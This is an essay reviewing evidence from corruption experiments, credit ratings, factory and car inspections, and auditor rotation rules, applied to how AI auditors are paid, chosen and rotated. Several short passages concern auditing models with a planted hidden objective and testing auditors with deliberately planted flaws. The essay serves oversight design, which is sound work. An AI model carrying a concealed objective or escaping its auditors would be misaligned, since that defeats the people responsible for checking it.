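Unlike the Gujarat study, a laboratory experiment can change one rule at a time. *Staff Rotation* (Abbink, 1999) tested regularly rotating officials in posts vulnerable to corruption, a policy the German government had just announced. Participants were mostly students in Bonn. Half played firms and half played officials for 30 rounds, earning points they exchanged for cash. The instructions did not mention bribery.

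In each round, a firm could offer an official up to nine points, and making an offer cost two points. If the official accepted, the payment tripled. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave the two players 36 points each, and a corrupt one, which gave the firm 56 points and the official 30 but took three from each of the 16 other participants. Every accepted bribe also carried a 0.3% risk that both players would be disqualified and lose everything they had earned.

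If a firm offers six points and the official accepts and returns the favour, both end the round with 48. If the official keeps the bribe but decides honestly, the official gets 54 and the firm 28. An official who cares only about the current round will therefore take the bribe and do nothing in return, and a firm that foresees this will not offer one. Corruption requires some other motive, such as the hope of more bribes later or a sense of obligation.

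Abbink compared 18 fixed pairs with 54 participants who got a new partner at random each round and could not tell who it was. Rotation reduced the average bribe by 44%, from 2.93 to 1.65 points. Corrupt decisions fell by two thirds, from 43.3% of rounds to 14.3%. Officials who received an offer also reciprocated less often, so the fall did not come only from firms offering less.

The effect is large, but participants were not randomly assigned to the two conditions, because the fixed pairs came from an earlier study that used the same game. Some corruption persisted among strangers who had no prospect of a future reward, which fits Tirole's suggestion that honour can sustain a corrupt bargain even in a short relationship.

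Later experiments broadly agree that rotation reduces corruption among officials, but they agree less about its effect on the people who bribe them. *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany* found that officials in both countries returned favours less often when they faced strangers. German participants playing firms anticipated this and offered fewer and smaller bribes. *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle* (Fisar, Krčál and colleagues, 2020) studied officials who had committed to returning the favour if they took a bribe. Rotation did not change the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer of them and made fewer harmful decisions. A developer might keep trying to influence auditors who rotate, even if it succeeds less often.

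### Joint decisions and the choice of auditor

Another common safeguard, requiring two officials to agree on a decision so that each restrains the other, can backfire. Schickora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, found more corruption when two participants decided together than when one decided alone. A joint signature gives two people the chance to talk each other into a corrupt choice and to share the blame. A back-check avoids this if the second inspector works separately and doesn't need the first one's agreement. For AI audits, this favours having two teams write separate reports rather than negotiate a joint one.

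Accounting researchers have run games closer to an ordinary company audit. Dopuch, King and Schwartz (2001), in *An Experimental Investigation of Retention and Rotation Requirements*, compared mandatory rotation, mandatory retention (which stops a client from dismissing its auditor during a fixed term), both, and neither. Participants playing auditors were less willing to bias reports in management's favour under the two regimes with rotation. This fits the theoretical argument that a guaranteed term with possible renewal only postpones the pressure to please the client.

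In Mayhew and Pike (2004), *Does Investor Selection of Auditors Enhance Auditor Independence?*, auditors compromised their independence significantly less often when investors, rather than managers, had the power to hire and fire them. The result supports taking the choice of auditor away from the company being audited, but an AI developer's investors would be an odd replacement. They could lose money if an audit delayed a profitable model, while many of the people at risk from that model own no shares. A regulator or a fund that represents the public would be more like the investors in the experiment, who wanted accurate reports.

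### Disclosure of conflicts of interest

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that disclosing a conflict of interest can make the conflicted person's advice worse. Disclosure is easier than removing the conflict and, in theory, lets readers discount the advice.

Cain's dissertation, also titled *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, gives the details. The researchers recruited 147 students at Carnegie Mellon University and made some of them advisers, who could examine jars of coins closely. The others, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, then estimated its value using an adviser's written suggestion. Estimators always earned more for accurate estimates. Some advisers also earned more when the estimate was accurate, but others earned more when it was high. The jars were worth $18.16 on average.

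| What the adviser gained from | Average advice | Average excess over the adviser's private estimate |
|---|---|---|
| An accurate estimate, disclosed | $16.48 | Less than $1 |
| A high estimate, undisclosed | $20.16 | $3.32 |
| A high estimate, disclosed | $24.16 | More than $7 |

Disclosure therefore more than doubled the exaggeration. Cain suggests that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect estimators to discount their advice, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. The estimators did not discount the advice enough to protect themselves. According to AcaWiki's summary of *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, those who knew about the conflict made higher guesses than those who did not.

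People find it hard to ignore a number they have seen. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the size of the US population after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Some learned that the suggestion came from a person trying to push their answer up or down. The suggestions strongly influenced the answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

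Disclosure looks better when advisers can avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare*, Sah and Loewenstein (2013) asked people to estimate the number of filled dots in a large grid, with help from an adviser who knew the answer. In their first experiment, with 97 pairs, every adviser earned more if the estimate was too high. Disclosure again made advice more biased. Advisers exaggerated by 92 dots on average when they had to disclose this incentive and by 29 when they did not.

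In the second experiment, with 101 pairs, advisers could choose between pay that rewarded accuracy and pay that rewarded overestimates. Without disclosure, 63% accepted the conflict, but only 33% did when they had to disclose it. The average exaggeration fell from 62 dots to 8, and the share of people who got the answer right rose from 14% to 35%. In a third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisers, 39% accepted the conflict without disclosure, 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 23% when it was voluntary. When disclosure was voluntary, the other person was told if an adviser had declined to disclose, so advisers could not hide a conflict by saying nothing.

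Evidence from medicine is mixed. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* reviews studies of laws that make drug companies' payments to doctors public. In Massachusetts, such a law reduced prescriptions of several types of drug. A federal law had little effect on average payments but concentrated them on fewer doctors. In states that required public posting, payments fell for doctors who had been receiving less than $100 and rose for those receiving more. Publicity may deter people with small conflicts of interest but not those with large ones.

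The experiments support different rules for conflicts that AI auditors can avoid and conflicts they can't. An auditor can refuse shares in a developer or a side consulting contract, so compulsory disclosure may persuade some to refuse them. METR could, in principle, have declined OpenAI's free credits and found another way to pay for its experiments. But as long as developers choose and pay their auditors, those auditors can't avoid that conflict. Disclosing it would tell readers what they probably already know, and might make the auditor feel freer to be lenient. However, the laboratory advisers were anonymous and had no professional reputation to lose, so AI auditors whose identities are known may respond to disclosure more cautiously.

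### Differences between pollution audits and AI audits

The Gujarat result that transfers most easily to AI is that the same audit firms reported differently when they worked under different terms. Some AI auditors are non-profits whose staff care a great deal about safety, so they may start out more honest than Gujarat's auditors and have less room to improve. But a developer or regulator should not rely on auditors' good character when it could also remove their incentive to please the client.

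Gujarat's old market also shows the risk of paying auditors less than an audit costs to do. If competition or a cap pushed the price of an AI audit below the cost of thorough work, the auditor would have to find money elsewhere or leave out some tests, and an outsider reading the report might not notice which were missing.

Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms were active in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, and more firms volunteered for the new system than it needed. By contrast, few organisations can yet examine a frontier model in depth. If a regulator draws from only three, a developer can expect to see each of them again soon and has reason to stay on friendly terms with them all. Abbink's participants also rotated among only three partners, but they did not know this and could not recognise one another. An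 AI developer would recognise a returning auditor, so rotation among a few auditors would probably reduce corruption by less than it did in his experiment.

Abbink's game also left out friendship. Participants sat in separate cubicles and never learned who their partners were, so the experiment could test whether rotation disrupts an exchange of favours, but not whether it prevents capture through familiarity. The game also left out the effort of learning a new job, which Abbink said governments should weigh against the fall in corruption. Duflo and colleagues think assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. The same is probably true where an auditor must learn a developer's code and training systems. Accounting's experience with partner rotation provides better evidence on this drawback, because it involves real professionals and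 complex clients.

Back-checks are the hardest part of the reform to copy. Two people can measure the same chimney with the same equipment and compare the results. But an AI auditor may have to judge whether a model is likely to deceive its users, or whether a developer's safeguards are good enough, and two honest teams may well disagree on such questions.

Pollution readings also vary from day to day, but the researchers could average many of them. Suppose two honest AI auditors who test the same model typically differ by 10 points on some risk score (the standard deviation of the difference), and a biased auditor understates the risk by 5 points. After 100 independent back-checks, the average difference has a standard error of only 1 point (10/√100), so the bias is easy to detect. After four back-checks, the standard error is 5 points, as large as the bias. If an AI auditor completes four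 audits a year, detecting this bias from the scores alone would take many years of back-checks, and pay based on those scores would depend mostly on luck.

A regulator can still check the parts of an AI audit that have definite answers. It can save a copy of the model and rerun the auditor's tests on it, and it can use the logs to find out whether the auditor ran every test described in the report and whether the report omits an unfavourable result. These checks would catch an auditor who invented or skipped measurements, as many did in Gujarat, but would be much less useful against one who ran every test honestly and then interpreted the results too generously.

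Another option is to test auditors with a known flaw. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) for the person in charge to secretly change something and see whether the inspector reports it. They did not need to do this in Gujarat because they could measure pollution directly. The auditing game at Anthropic was similar, since the experimenters knew what objective they had planted. A regulator could arrange for a developer to plant a flaw in one of the models it submits, then see whether the auditor finds it. However, the developer could warn a friendly auditor. Finding a planted flaw also does not prove that an auditor would find a natural one, which may look quite different.

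Paying AI auditors for accuracy would need similar care. If they earned a bonus for agreeing with a second team, they might choose familiar tests that the second team was likely to run over original ones. The bonus could also conflict with the open letter on embedded evaluators, which opposes any payment that depends on findings. A flat fee that covers thorough work, along with checks for invented or missing results, would keep more of the benefits seen in Gujarat without these problems.

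None of the experiments involved valuable secrets. Gujarat's back-checkers needed only samples of air and water, whereas a second team checking an AI audit might need model weights or internal records. The experiments therefore cannot show how much risk of leaks a regulator should accept for a given improvement in auditors' honesty.

Even an accurate AI audit may change little if the developer expects no penalty, lost sales or delay after failing it. Gujarat's dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator had the power to shut them down and had used it.

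## Studies of inspectors paid by the firms they inspect

In Gujarat, researchers could change how a regulator hired and paid its auditors. Most other evidence on client-pays inspection comes from ordinary records of bond ratings, factory audits and car tests. Researchers compare the results of inspectors who worked under different terms. These studies cover working professionals and as many as 28 million inspections, but nobody assigned the terms at random. Researchers also rarely know what an accurate inspection would have found, so they infer bias from patterns in the results.

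### Bond ratings before and after issuers began to pay

A credit rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Until about 1970, agencies sold their grades to investors. Moody's then began charging the issuers, the companies that sell the bonds, and Standard and Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' grades for the same corporate bonds between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher grades than S&P. After S&P switched, its grades rose and the difference disappeared.

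S&P's grades rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered the interest rate on a bond by 0.1 percentage points and saved the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices. S&P raised its grades only where its conflict of interest was stronger, on bonds likely to bring it higher fees and on bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a better grade.

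Comparing grades for the same bond rules out a general improvement in companies' finances as the cause of the higher grades, though it assumes that Moody's kept its own standards steady. A more serious objection is that the higher grades may have been more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that agencies predicted default more accurately and in a more timely way after they began charging issuers, relative to agencies that charged investors. Companies that received more optimistic grades from issuer-paid agencies also later earned higher profits. Bonsall argues that a contract with the issuer gives the agency more private information.

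Both explanations could be right. An agency that knows little about a company may grade it cautiously, so better information could raise grades on average. Weak borrowers may also have the most private information to offer. But better information alone does not easily explain higher grades for the bonds with the highest fees. If payment brought both leniency and information, a rule that stopped AI developers from paying auditors could make audits more honest but less well informed, unless it also guaranteed auditors access.

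### Factory audits and the people who carry them out

Brands that buy from overseas factories often hire auditing companies to check working conditions. These audits can miss obvious dangers. In 2012, auditors certified that a factory in Pakistan met a respected labour standard. Weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows.

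*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) examined 16,795 audits that one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories, such as industry, could not explain the results. They also adjusted for the number of previous audits, since factories tend to fix problems between visits. The average audit recorded 6.5 violations.

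| Feature of the audit | Change in violations recorded |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 0.6 fewer |
| A team member had audited the factory before | 0.3 fewer |
| The best-trained team member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more |
| The team was all female, instead of all male | 0.35 more |
| The team was mixed, instead of all male | Almost 0.5 more |
| The visit was unannounced | 0.2 more, which could be chance |

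Auditors recorded about 8% fewer violations when the factory or its agent paid. The effect may be larger when a firm also chooses its auditor. In this sample, the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory that paid probably had less influence over the auditor than an AI developer normally has over an auditor it pays.

The result for repeat visits could reflect capture through familiarity, but returning auditors might also just look for the same problems as before. Short and colleagues could not tell these explanations apart. Several managers at auditing companies told them that sending the same people back could make an audit quicker and cheaper, so a company under pressure to cut costs has a reason not to rotate its staff. Because all the auditors worked for one company, the study cannot show whether replacing the whole audit firm would have a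 different effect.

Skill and team composition mattered too. Mixed teams recorded more violations than all-male teams, and the gap was almost as large as the effect of who paid. Interviews suggested that this was partly because factories tend to have mostly female workers, who speak more openly to female auditors. More experienced teams also recorded more violations, though each extra year added less. Training in auditing helped, but a graduate degree made no clear difference. For AI audits, this suggests that a regulator should consider whether an auditor can get staff to talk, as well as who pays.

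The main weakness is that the researchers knew how many violations each team recorded but not how many existed. A team that recorded more may have been more thorough or just fussier, and nobody repeated the inspections to find out which. The auditing company also did not assign its teams at random. It said it chose them by language, availability and the need for a qualified lead auditor, so there is little reason to suspect that it sent lenient teams to particular factories.

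### Competition between garages

Competition may make inspections less accurate, although economists usually expect it to improve a service. The customer may want a pass more than an accurate result, and having more inspectors to choose from makes it easier to leave a strict one. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined this using 28 million vehicle emissions tests from New York State between 2007 and 2010. State-licensed private garages did the tests, and the state fixed the price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. The garages had much more money at stake in repairs. For instance, servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost over $2,200 a year. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year.

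For each of the 11,423 garages, the researchers counted the rivals within 0.2 miles. Each additional rival raised the pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or 0.09 after they allowed for differences in the cars, their mileage and the area. The effect is small, but only 7% of cars failed, so with each additional rival, garages passed about one in every 100 cars they would otherwise have failed.

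Garages in areas with many competitors might have had higher pass rates for reasons other than lenient testing, so Bennett and colleagues looked at cases where competition should not matter. They found 442 garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and so had no customers to lose. Pass rates at these garages did not rise with the number of garages nearby. Owners of luxury cars were less likely than other owners to switch garages when there were others nearby, and competition had no clear effect on their cars' pass rates either.

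Another comparison was between older and newer cars, because one way of cheating the computerised test worked better on older ones. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes, but this also resets several indicators, which become ready again only after the car has been driven for a while. Cars from 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators not ready, but newer cars could have only one. Each additional rival raised older cars' pass rate by 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on newer cars. This is strong evidence of cheating, although the researchers never examined the cars.

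State oversight did not prevent this pattern. In 2010 alone, the state carried out almost 7,000 open and undercover audits of garages, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. The study measures only the leniency that competition added, so total leniency may have been much greater. Pierce and Snyder found in *Discretion and manipulation by experts* that when a state tightened its emissions standards, more than half of the vehicles newly at risk of failing passed immediately.

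New garages responded to rivals most strongly. With no rival nearby, they were stricter than established garages, but each rival raised their pass rate at least three times as much as it raised that of established garages. They had good reason to worry about losing customers, since 40% stopped testing within a year. Many AI auditors are also new and looking for clients, so they may face similar pressure as more organisations enter the field.

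Careful market design may not prevent leniency. Sweden ended its state monopoly on car inspections but regulated the new market heavily, partly to discourage inspectors from breaking the rules. Habte and Holm (2022), in *Competition Makes Inspectors More Lenient*, studied 22.5 million inspections from 2010 to 2015 and found that inspectors were still more lenient where stations faced more competition. Car owners did benefit in other ways. Habte (2018), in *Essays on competition and consumer choice*, found that competition led stations to open for longer, and that having stations closer to home was worth around 100 kronor to the average customer.

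If a regulator set a standard fee for AI audits but let developers choose their auditors, the market would be similar to New York's for car inspections. With the price fixed, auditors could compete by being quicker or more helpful, but also by being more lenient. In New York, competition did little harm for newer cars, whose test was harder to manipulate. Competition between AI auditors may therefore be safer for fixed tests, such as measuring how often a model refuses dangerous requests, than for judgements about whether a developer's safeguards are adequate.

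### When reputation keeps inspectors strict

A common reply is that inspectors have a reputation to protect. In Strausz's model, concern for reputation can keep a certifier honest, but the evidence from credit ratings is mixed.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) studied the growth of a third major agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated. As Fitch expanded, the other two gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. But Fitch may have gained business in industries whose ratings were rising for other reasons. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) accounted for such differences between industries and found no relationship between Fitch's market share and ratings. This weakens the case that competition inflated bond ratings, though it does not affect the evidence from car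 inspections.

A new competitor can be stricter than the incumbent. A.M. Best had a monopoly on rating insurance companies until S&P entered the market. Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2012), in *Information effect of entry into credit ratings market*, found that S&P required higher standards for a similar grade. The insurers that sought an S&P rating tended to be better than average for their A.M. Best grade, and a second rating helped them stand out. Safer AI developers might likewise choose a strict auditor if their customers or regulators can tell a strict audit from an easy one and reward the strict one.

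*For credit rating agencies, reputation matters* (Weidner, 2022) describes a later study by Bonsall and colleagues of ratings of 537 companies from 2003 to 2015. The study found that agencies gave riskier companies more accurate and timely ratings, even though those companies paid for them. Mistakes about risky companies are easier to notice, and investors will blame an agency if a company it gave its top grade goes bankrupt a year later. Bonsall believes that agencies therefore put their best analysts on risky companies, but he acknowledges that the results do not rule out inflated ratings elsewhere.

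Reputation disciplines inspectors best when their mistakes soon become public and people can trace the mistakes to them. This is a problem for AI audits because a model's hidden flaw may never cause a visible incident, and if it does, the developer may have changed the model since the audit. An inspector may also put this year's income ahead of its reputation. After the 2007 financial crisis, Moody's employees testified to Congress that once the company had listed on the stock market, it pushed staff to focus on revenue and market share.

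Concern about inflated ratings has also returned in newer markets. Tricolor, a US lender to car buyers with poor credit, collapsed in 2025. Alternative Credit Investor's *Insurers and private credit* (2025) reports that the collapse added to fears that ratings of private loans are "systemically inflated", although one agency had warned beforehand that it might downgrade Tricolor.

### Payment by investors

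If payment by the inspected firm causes leniency, inspectors could instead charge the people who rely on their reports. Credit rating agencies did this before the 1970s, but they struggled to make money because investors could use a rating without paying once it became known. Bush says in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* that charging issuers solved this problem and also gave agencies access to non-public information.

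Investors have conflicts of interest too. *Ratings Reform* (2014) points out that they dislike downgrades, which can reduce the value of bonds they already own. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which Tang, Peytcheva and Li asked graduate business students to act as analysts and rate two companies. The students gave higher ratings when an important client would profit from a rise in the company's value, and lower ratings when the client would profit from a fall. The bias was smaller when the students knew that the company's other investors were sophisticated and might scrutinise the rating.

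The same bias may occur at Egan-Jones, an agency that earns most of its revenue from investors' subscriptions. *Conflicts of interest in subscriber-paid credit ratings* (2024) found that when more of the agency's clients held a company's bonds or shares, its ratings of that company were more optimistic and less accurate, and it was slower to downgrade them. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones also tended to upgrade bonds that paid more interest. Financial rules often require institutions to hold more capital against bonds with poor ratings, so customers can benefit from an inaccurately high rating, which lets them hold less capital against a risky bond.

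Direct comparisons of credit rating agencies do not clearly favour charging issuers or charging investors. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P, which charges issuers, was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, which charges investors. Fitch also charges issuers, but it was less strict than Egan-Jones and no more accurate. Other differences between agencies seem to matter at least as much as who pays them.

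The factory audits produced better results when someone other than the inspected firm paid, probably because the brands that bought from a factory could be hurt by a scandal there. A useful test of any funding model is whether whoever pays would lose something if the auditor missed a serious problem.

### Funding models that separate payment from findings

The options below differ in who pays the auditor and in how much influence the inspected firm keeps.

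| Funding model | Evidence so far | Main remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Investors pay | Not clearly more accurate for bond ratings | Investors may want a favourable report |
| A buyer that relies on the result pays | Auditors recorded more violations at factories | The buyer may care only about its own reputation |
| A central pool pays, with random assignment | Far fewer false reports in Gujarat, where researchers also introduced back-checks | Needs enough qualified auditors |
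| A levy on all the inspected firms pays | Not tested in these studies | Firms can lobby to reduce it |
| Insurers pay | Not tested in these studies | Insurers care mainly about harm they cover |
| The auditor refuses fees | Not tested in these studies | The auditor needs donors and access |

Under a levy, every AI developer would pay into a central pool like the one in Gujarat, perhaps in proportion to its revenue or computing power. The regulator would also need to assign the auditors, because developers could otherwise still choose lenient ones.

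An insurer that covers a developer's losses would want to know about dangerous flaws, and it could charge more or refuse cover after a bad audit. But if a policy pays out at most $100 million, the insurer loses the same amount from an accident that causes $100 million of damage as from one that causes $10 billion. So it would have too little reason to pay for audits that look for the worst risks.

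A regulator can also carry out audits itself. Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared audit systems in nine industries and found that public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and the information was sensitive, as in aviation safety and nuclear cybersecurity. They recommend that public bodies take part directly in AI evaluations that need deep access, and leave more of the routine work to private auditors under public oversight. Large jurisdictions might need hundreds of staff for this. The study describes how governments organise audits but doesn't measure which systems work best.

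Private inspectors are sometimes stricter than public ones. Basten and Kartasheva (2025), in *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?*, found that A.M. Best assessed insurers' exposure to natural disasters more adequately than US regulators' capital standards did. A regulator that assigns AI auditors would need enough expertise to recognise good ones.

Refusing fees is the simplest way to avoid depending on a developer's money. Consumers Union, which tests household products, accepts no money from their manufacturers and is highly regarded partly for this reason. But it can buy the products it tests in shops. An AI auditor that refused fees would still depend on the developer's goodwill for access to unreleased models, which it cannot buy.

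None of these studies measured how depending on the firm for access affects auditors, so nobody knows how much of the benefit of refusing fees would remain if developers still controlled access. To find out, researchers would need to compare unpaid auditors who have a guaranteed right of access with unpaid auditors whom the firm can refuse to readmit.

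## Studies of rotation, long tenure and job moves to industry

An auditor who takes no money from a company may still go easy on people they have worked beside for years, or on a firm they hope to join. Organisations usually address the first problem by rotating auditors and the second by imposing cooling-off periods. In Abbink's laboratory game, rotation disrupted the exchange of favours, but his participants had no complicated business to learn. Accountants, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do, so their records show the drawbacks of rotation as well as its benefits.

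### Who has to move, and when

A rotation rule may replace one person, replace a whole audit firm or make two agencies take turns. If only the partner changes, the audit firm keeps its client, its files and most of its team. If the firm has to leave, the client starts again with auditors it doesn't know. If two agencies alternate, neither leaves for good, and the inspected company must deal with both.

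| Who rotates | Limit |
|---|---|
| The lead partner on the audit of a listed US company | Five years |
| The audit firm of a listed company, bank or insurer in the EU | Ten years; a country may allow 20 if the company puts the contract out to tender, or 24 if two firms audit it jointly |
| State and federal examiners of many US banks | They alternate every 12 or 18 months |
| The resident inspector at a US nuclear plant | Ten years since September 2025, previously seven |

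The US rule that lead audit partners must rotate comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also requires rotation of the partner who reviews the lead partner's work. Congress considered forcing companies to change audit firms as well, and ordered a study of the idea. Lennox's *Auditor tenure and rotation* recounts that the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, concluded in 2003 that this might not be the most efficient way to improve audits. The GAO cited the cost of changing firms and the loss of the old firm's knowledge of the company. In 2014, the EU chose to make changing firms mandatory.

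### Partner rotation in China and the United States

The best evidence in favour of rotating people comes from China, where a partner may sign a listed company's accounts for at most five years in a row. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, used records of audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor requires before a company publishes its accounts. These records show directly what the auditor changed, which outsiders normally have to guess from the published accounts.

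Corrections were more frequent in the new partner's first year, as one would expect when someone new examines the accounts. They were also more frequent in the departing partner's last year, probably because that partner expected the successor to read the files and notice anything that earlier audits had let pass. Rotation therefore seems to have worked partly as a back-check, with the successor as the second inspector. The improvement was concentrated in the years around the handover, so a five-year cycle would leave about three years without it. More corrections also do not necessarily mean better audits, since a partner who does not yet know the client may ask for needless ones.

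The benefit of rotation may also depend on the old partner staying away. China lets a partner return to the same client after only two years. *Rotate back or not after mandatory audit partner rotation* finds that returning partners tended to qualify their approval of former clients' accounts less often, which suggests they treated those clients more favourably. Companies may invite back the partners they found agreeable, so the short gap may not cause the favourable treatment, but it does little to end a comfortable relationship.

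American data are less encouraging. In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021) used confidential records from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms. The sample covered 3,300 clients of the six largest firms and 2,385 mandatory handovers between 2008 and 2014, according to CPA Practice Advisor (2020). On average, Gipper and colleagues found no sign that audits got worse as a partner's term went on, and little sign that a new partner improved them. A second US study, by Whited and colleagues, found some evidence that audit quality fell under the new partner.

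Audit hours rose and fees fell when a new partner took over. Both trends reversed over the following years, so by the end of a term the client was paying more for fewer hours. Since quality did not measurably fall, it is more likely that an experienced partner needed less time than that the partner had grown complacent. Audit firms also prepared for handovers through "shadowing", in which the next lead partner works alongside the current one. Shadowing preserves knowledge, but it also gives the outgoing partner time to pass on their opinion of the client.

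Several things could explain why China benefited from rotation and the United States did not. American partners already faced PCAOB inspections and expensive lawsuits, so rotation may have had less to correct. The measures also differ, because the Chinese study included corrections that were never made public. Finally, the law already limited American partners to five-year terms, so the American results give no reason to fear a partner's fourth or fifth year, but they cannot show the effects of much longer terms.

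### Firm rotation in Italy

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. The maximum tenure was nine years, first as a three-year term that the client could renew twice and then, after reforms in 2005 and 2006, as a single appointment. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied these forced changes in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*. In its first year, a new firm worked 17% more hours than normal and charged 16% less, so it earned about 28% less per hour (0.84/1.17 = 0.72). It more than recovered the discount through higher fees in later years. The audited earnings figures were of lower quality in the firm's first three years than later in its tenure.

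New auditors worked harder and still did worse, seemingly because they lacked their predecessors' expertise. Another study of the same Italian system suggests an additional reason why quality rose with time. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta, 2016) found that auditors insisted on more cautious accounting in their last three-year term than in the first two. In that last term, auditors had the most knowledge, but they also had the least to gain from pleasing the client, which could no longer reward them with renewal. The Italian data cannot easily separate the two effects.

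The studies do, however, point to the same contract, a single long term without renewal like the one Italy later adopted. It would give an auditor time to learn and remove the pressure to win another term. But it would not prevent friendships from forming, and a poor auditor would be hard to dismiss.

Evidence from voluntary changes is less useful. In *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (2017), an earlier version of their paper, Gipper and colleagues report that changes of audit firm and early changes of partner were more disruptive than scheduled partner rotation, and more likely to affect quality. But companies often change auditors early because something has gone wrong, and that problem could itself lower the quality of the accounts.

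### Bank examiners who take turns

Many American banks have a state charter and answer to two supervisors, the state's banking department and a federal agency. The two used to examine banks separately, sometimes in the same year. To reduce this burden, a 1994 law let them take turns, with an examination normally every 12 months, or every 18 for smaller banks. In *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013) used this alternation to compare the two supervisors' judgements of the same banks from 1996 to 2010. Because the turns followed a set schedule, federal examiners were not coming mainly when a bank was in trouble.

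Examiners grade a bank from 1 (sound) to 5 (in severe trouble), and only banks graded 1 or 2 alternated between federal and state examiners. Both applied the same rules, but federal examiners made 62% of the downgrades and only 45% of the upgrades. They also made 69% of the downgrades to grade 3 or worse. The difference was widest in the grade for a bank's management, where examiners have the most room for judgement. On average, a bank's grade worsened after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one.

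Under federal supervision, banks also reported more bad loans and lower profits, and held more capital. Some of these changes began shortly before the federal examiners were due, which suggests that banks were adjusting their books because they expected a stricter examination.

The leniency appears to have done harm. States whose examiners were most lenient compared with the federal ones had more bank failures, and more of their banks failed to repay government aid after the financial crisis. Those states may have had weaker banks to begin with, but a wider gap in leniency between an individual bank's two supervisors also predicted later distress. When banks went from being supervised by both agencies in every period to being supervised by each in turn, the stricter agency had half as many chances to intervene, and supervision became more lenient overall.

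Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. The examiners were most lenient where unemployment was high, which suggests that they feared for the local economy. Their agencies also had less money and fewer skilled staff. Rotating individual examiners within a state would have changed none of this, because each replacement would have had the same employer, budget and local loyalties.

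Supervisors objected that the study made the alternation look cleaner than it was. An official at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City said in American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* that the agencies talk to each other continually and that the main difference is who signs the report. If so, those discussions should have narrowed the gap between the agencies' grades, and the true difference in attitude could be even larger than the grades suggest.

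If two AI auditors alternated at a developer in the same way, a lenient one could undo part of what a strict one had achieved, and the developer could schedule its riskiest work for the lenient auditor's year. But alternation had the advantage of producing two sets of grades for the same banks, without which nobody could have measured how lenient the state examiners were. A regulator could keep this advantage and make it harder for the developer to prepare by choosing the next auditor at random and announcing the choice late.

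### How long a nuclear inspector may stay

The closest existing match to an embedded AI auditor may be the resident inspector at an American nuclear plant. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began stationing inspectors at plants full time in 1978, and they live nearby. When Congress asked about the programme two years later, it worried that inspectors would lose their objectivity through constant contact with the plant's staff. The NRC has since changed the maximum stay several times. *Discussion of Resident Inspector Demographics and the Balance Between Expertise and Objectivity* (Callan, 1997) gives the history up to the start of the seven-year limit.

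The GAO estimated in 1983 that an inspector typically needed one to two years to learn a plant. The last column below shows how much of a full stay would remain after that.

| From | Maximum stay | Main reason for the change | Share of the stay after learning the plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1980 | 3 years | Objectivity | 33–67% |
| 1981 | 5 years | High turnover and the cost of moving house | 60–80% |
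| 1984 | None fixed | Loss of experienced inspectors | Varies |
| 1988 | 5 years | Objectivity, a fresh look and experience for other offices | 60–80% |
| 1997 | 7 years | Savings on relocation | 71–86% |
| 2025 | 10 years | Difficulty filling posts | 80–90% |

Lost expertise was a good argument against the three-year limit, under which inspectors might spend most of their stay learning. It is a weaker argument for extending the limit from seven years to ten, which increases the share of the stay left after learning by only four to nine percentage points. The NRC did not rely on it much. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) says the commissioners approved the extension because of "continued difficulty" in staffing the posts. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) explains that the old limit made the job harder to fill because it forced inspectors to move at least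 every seven years.

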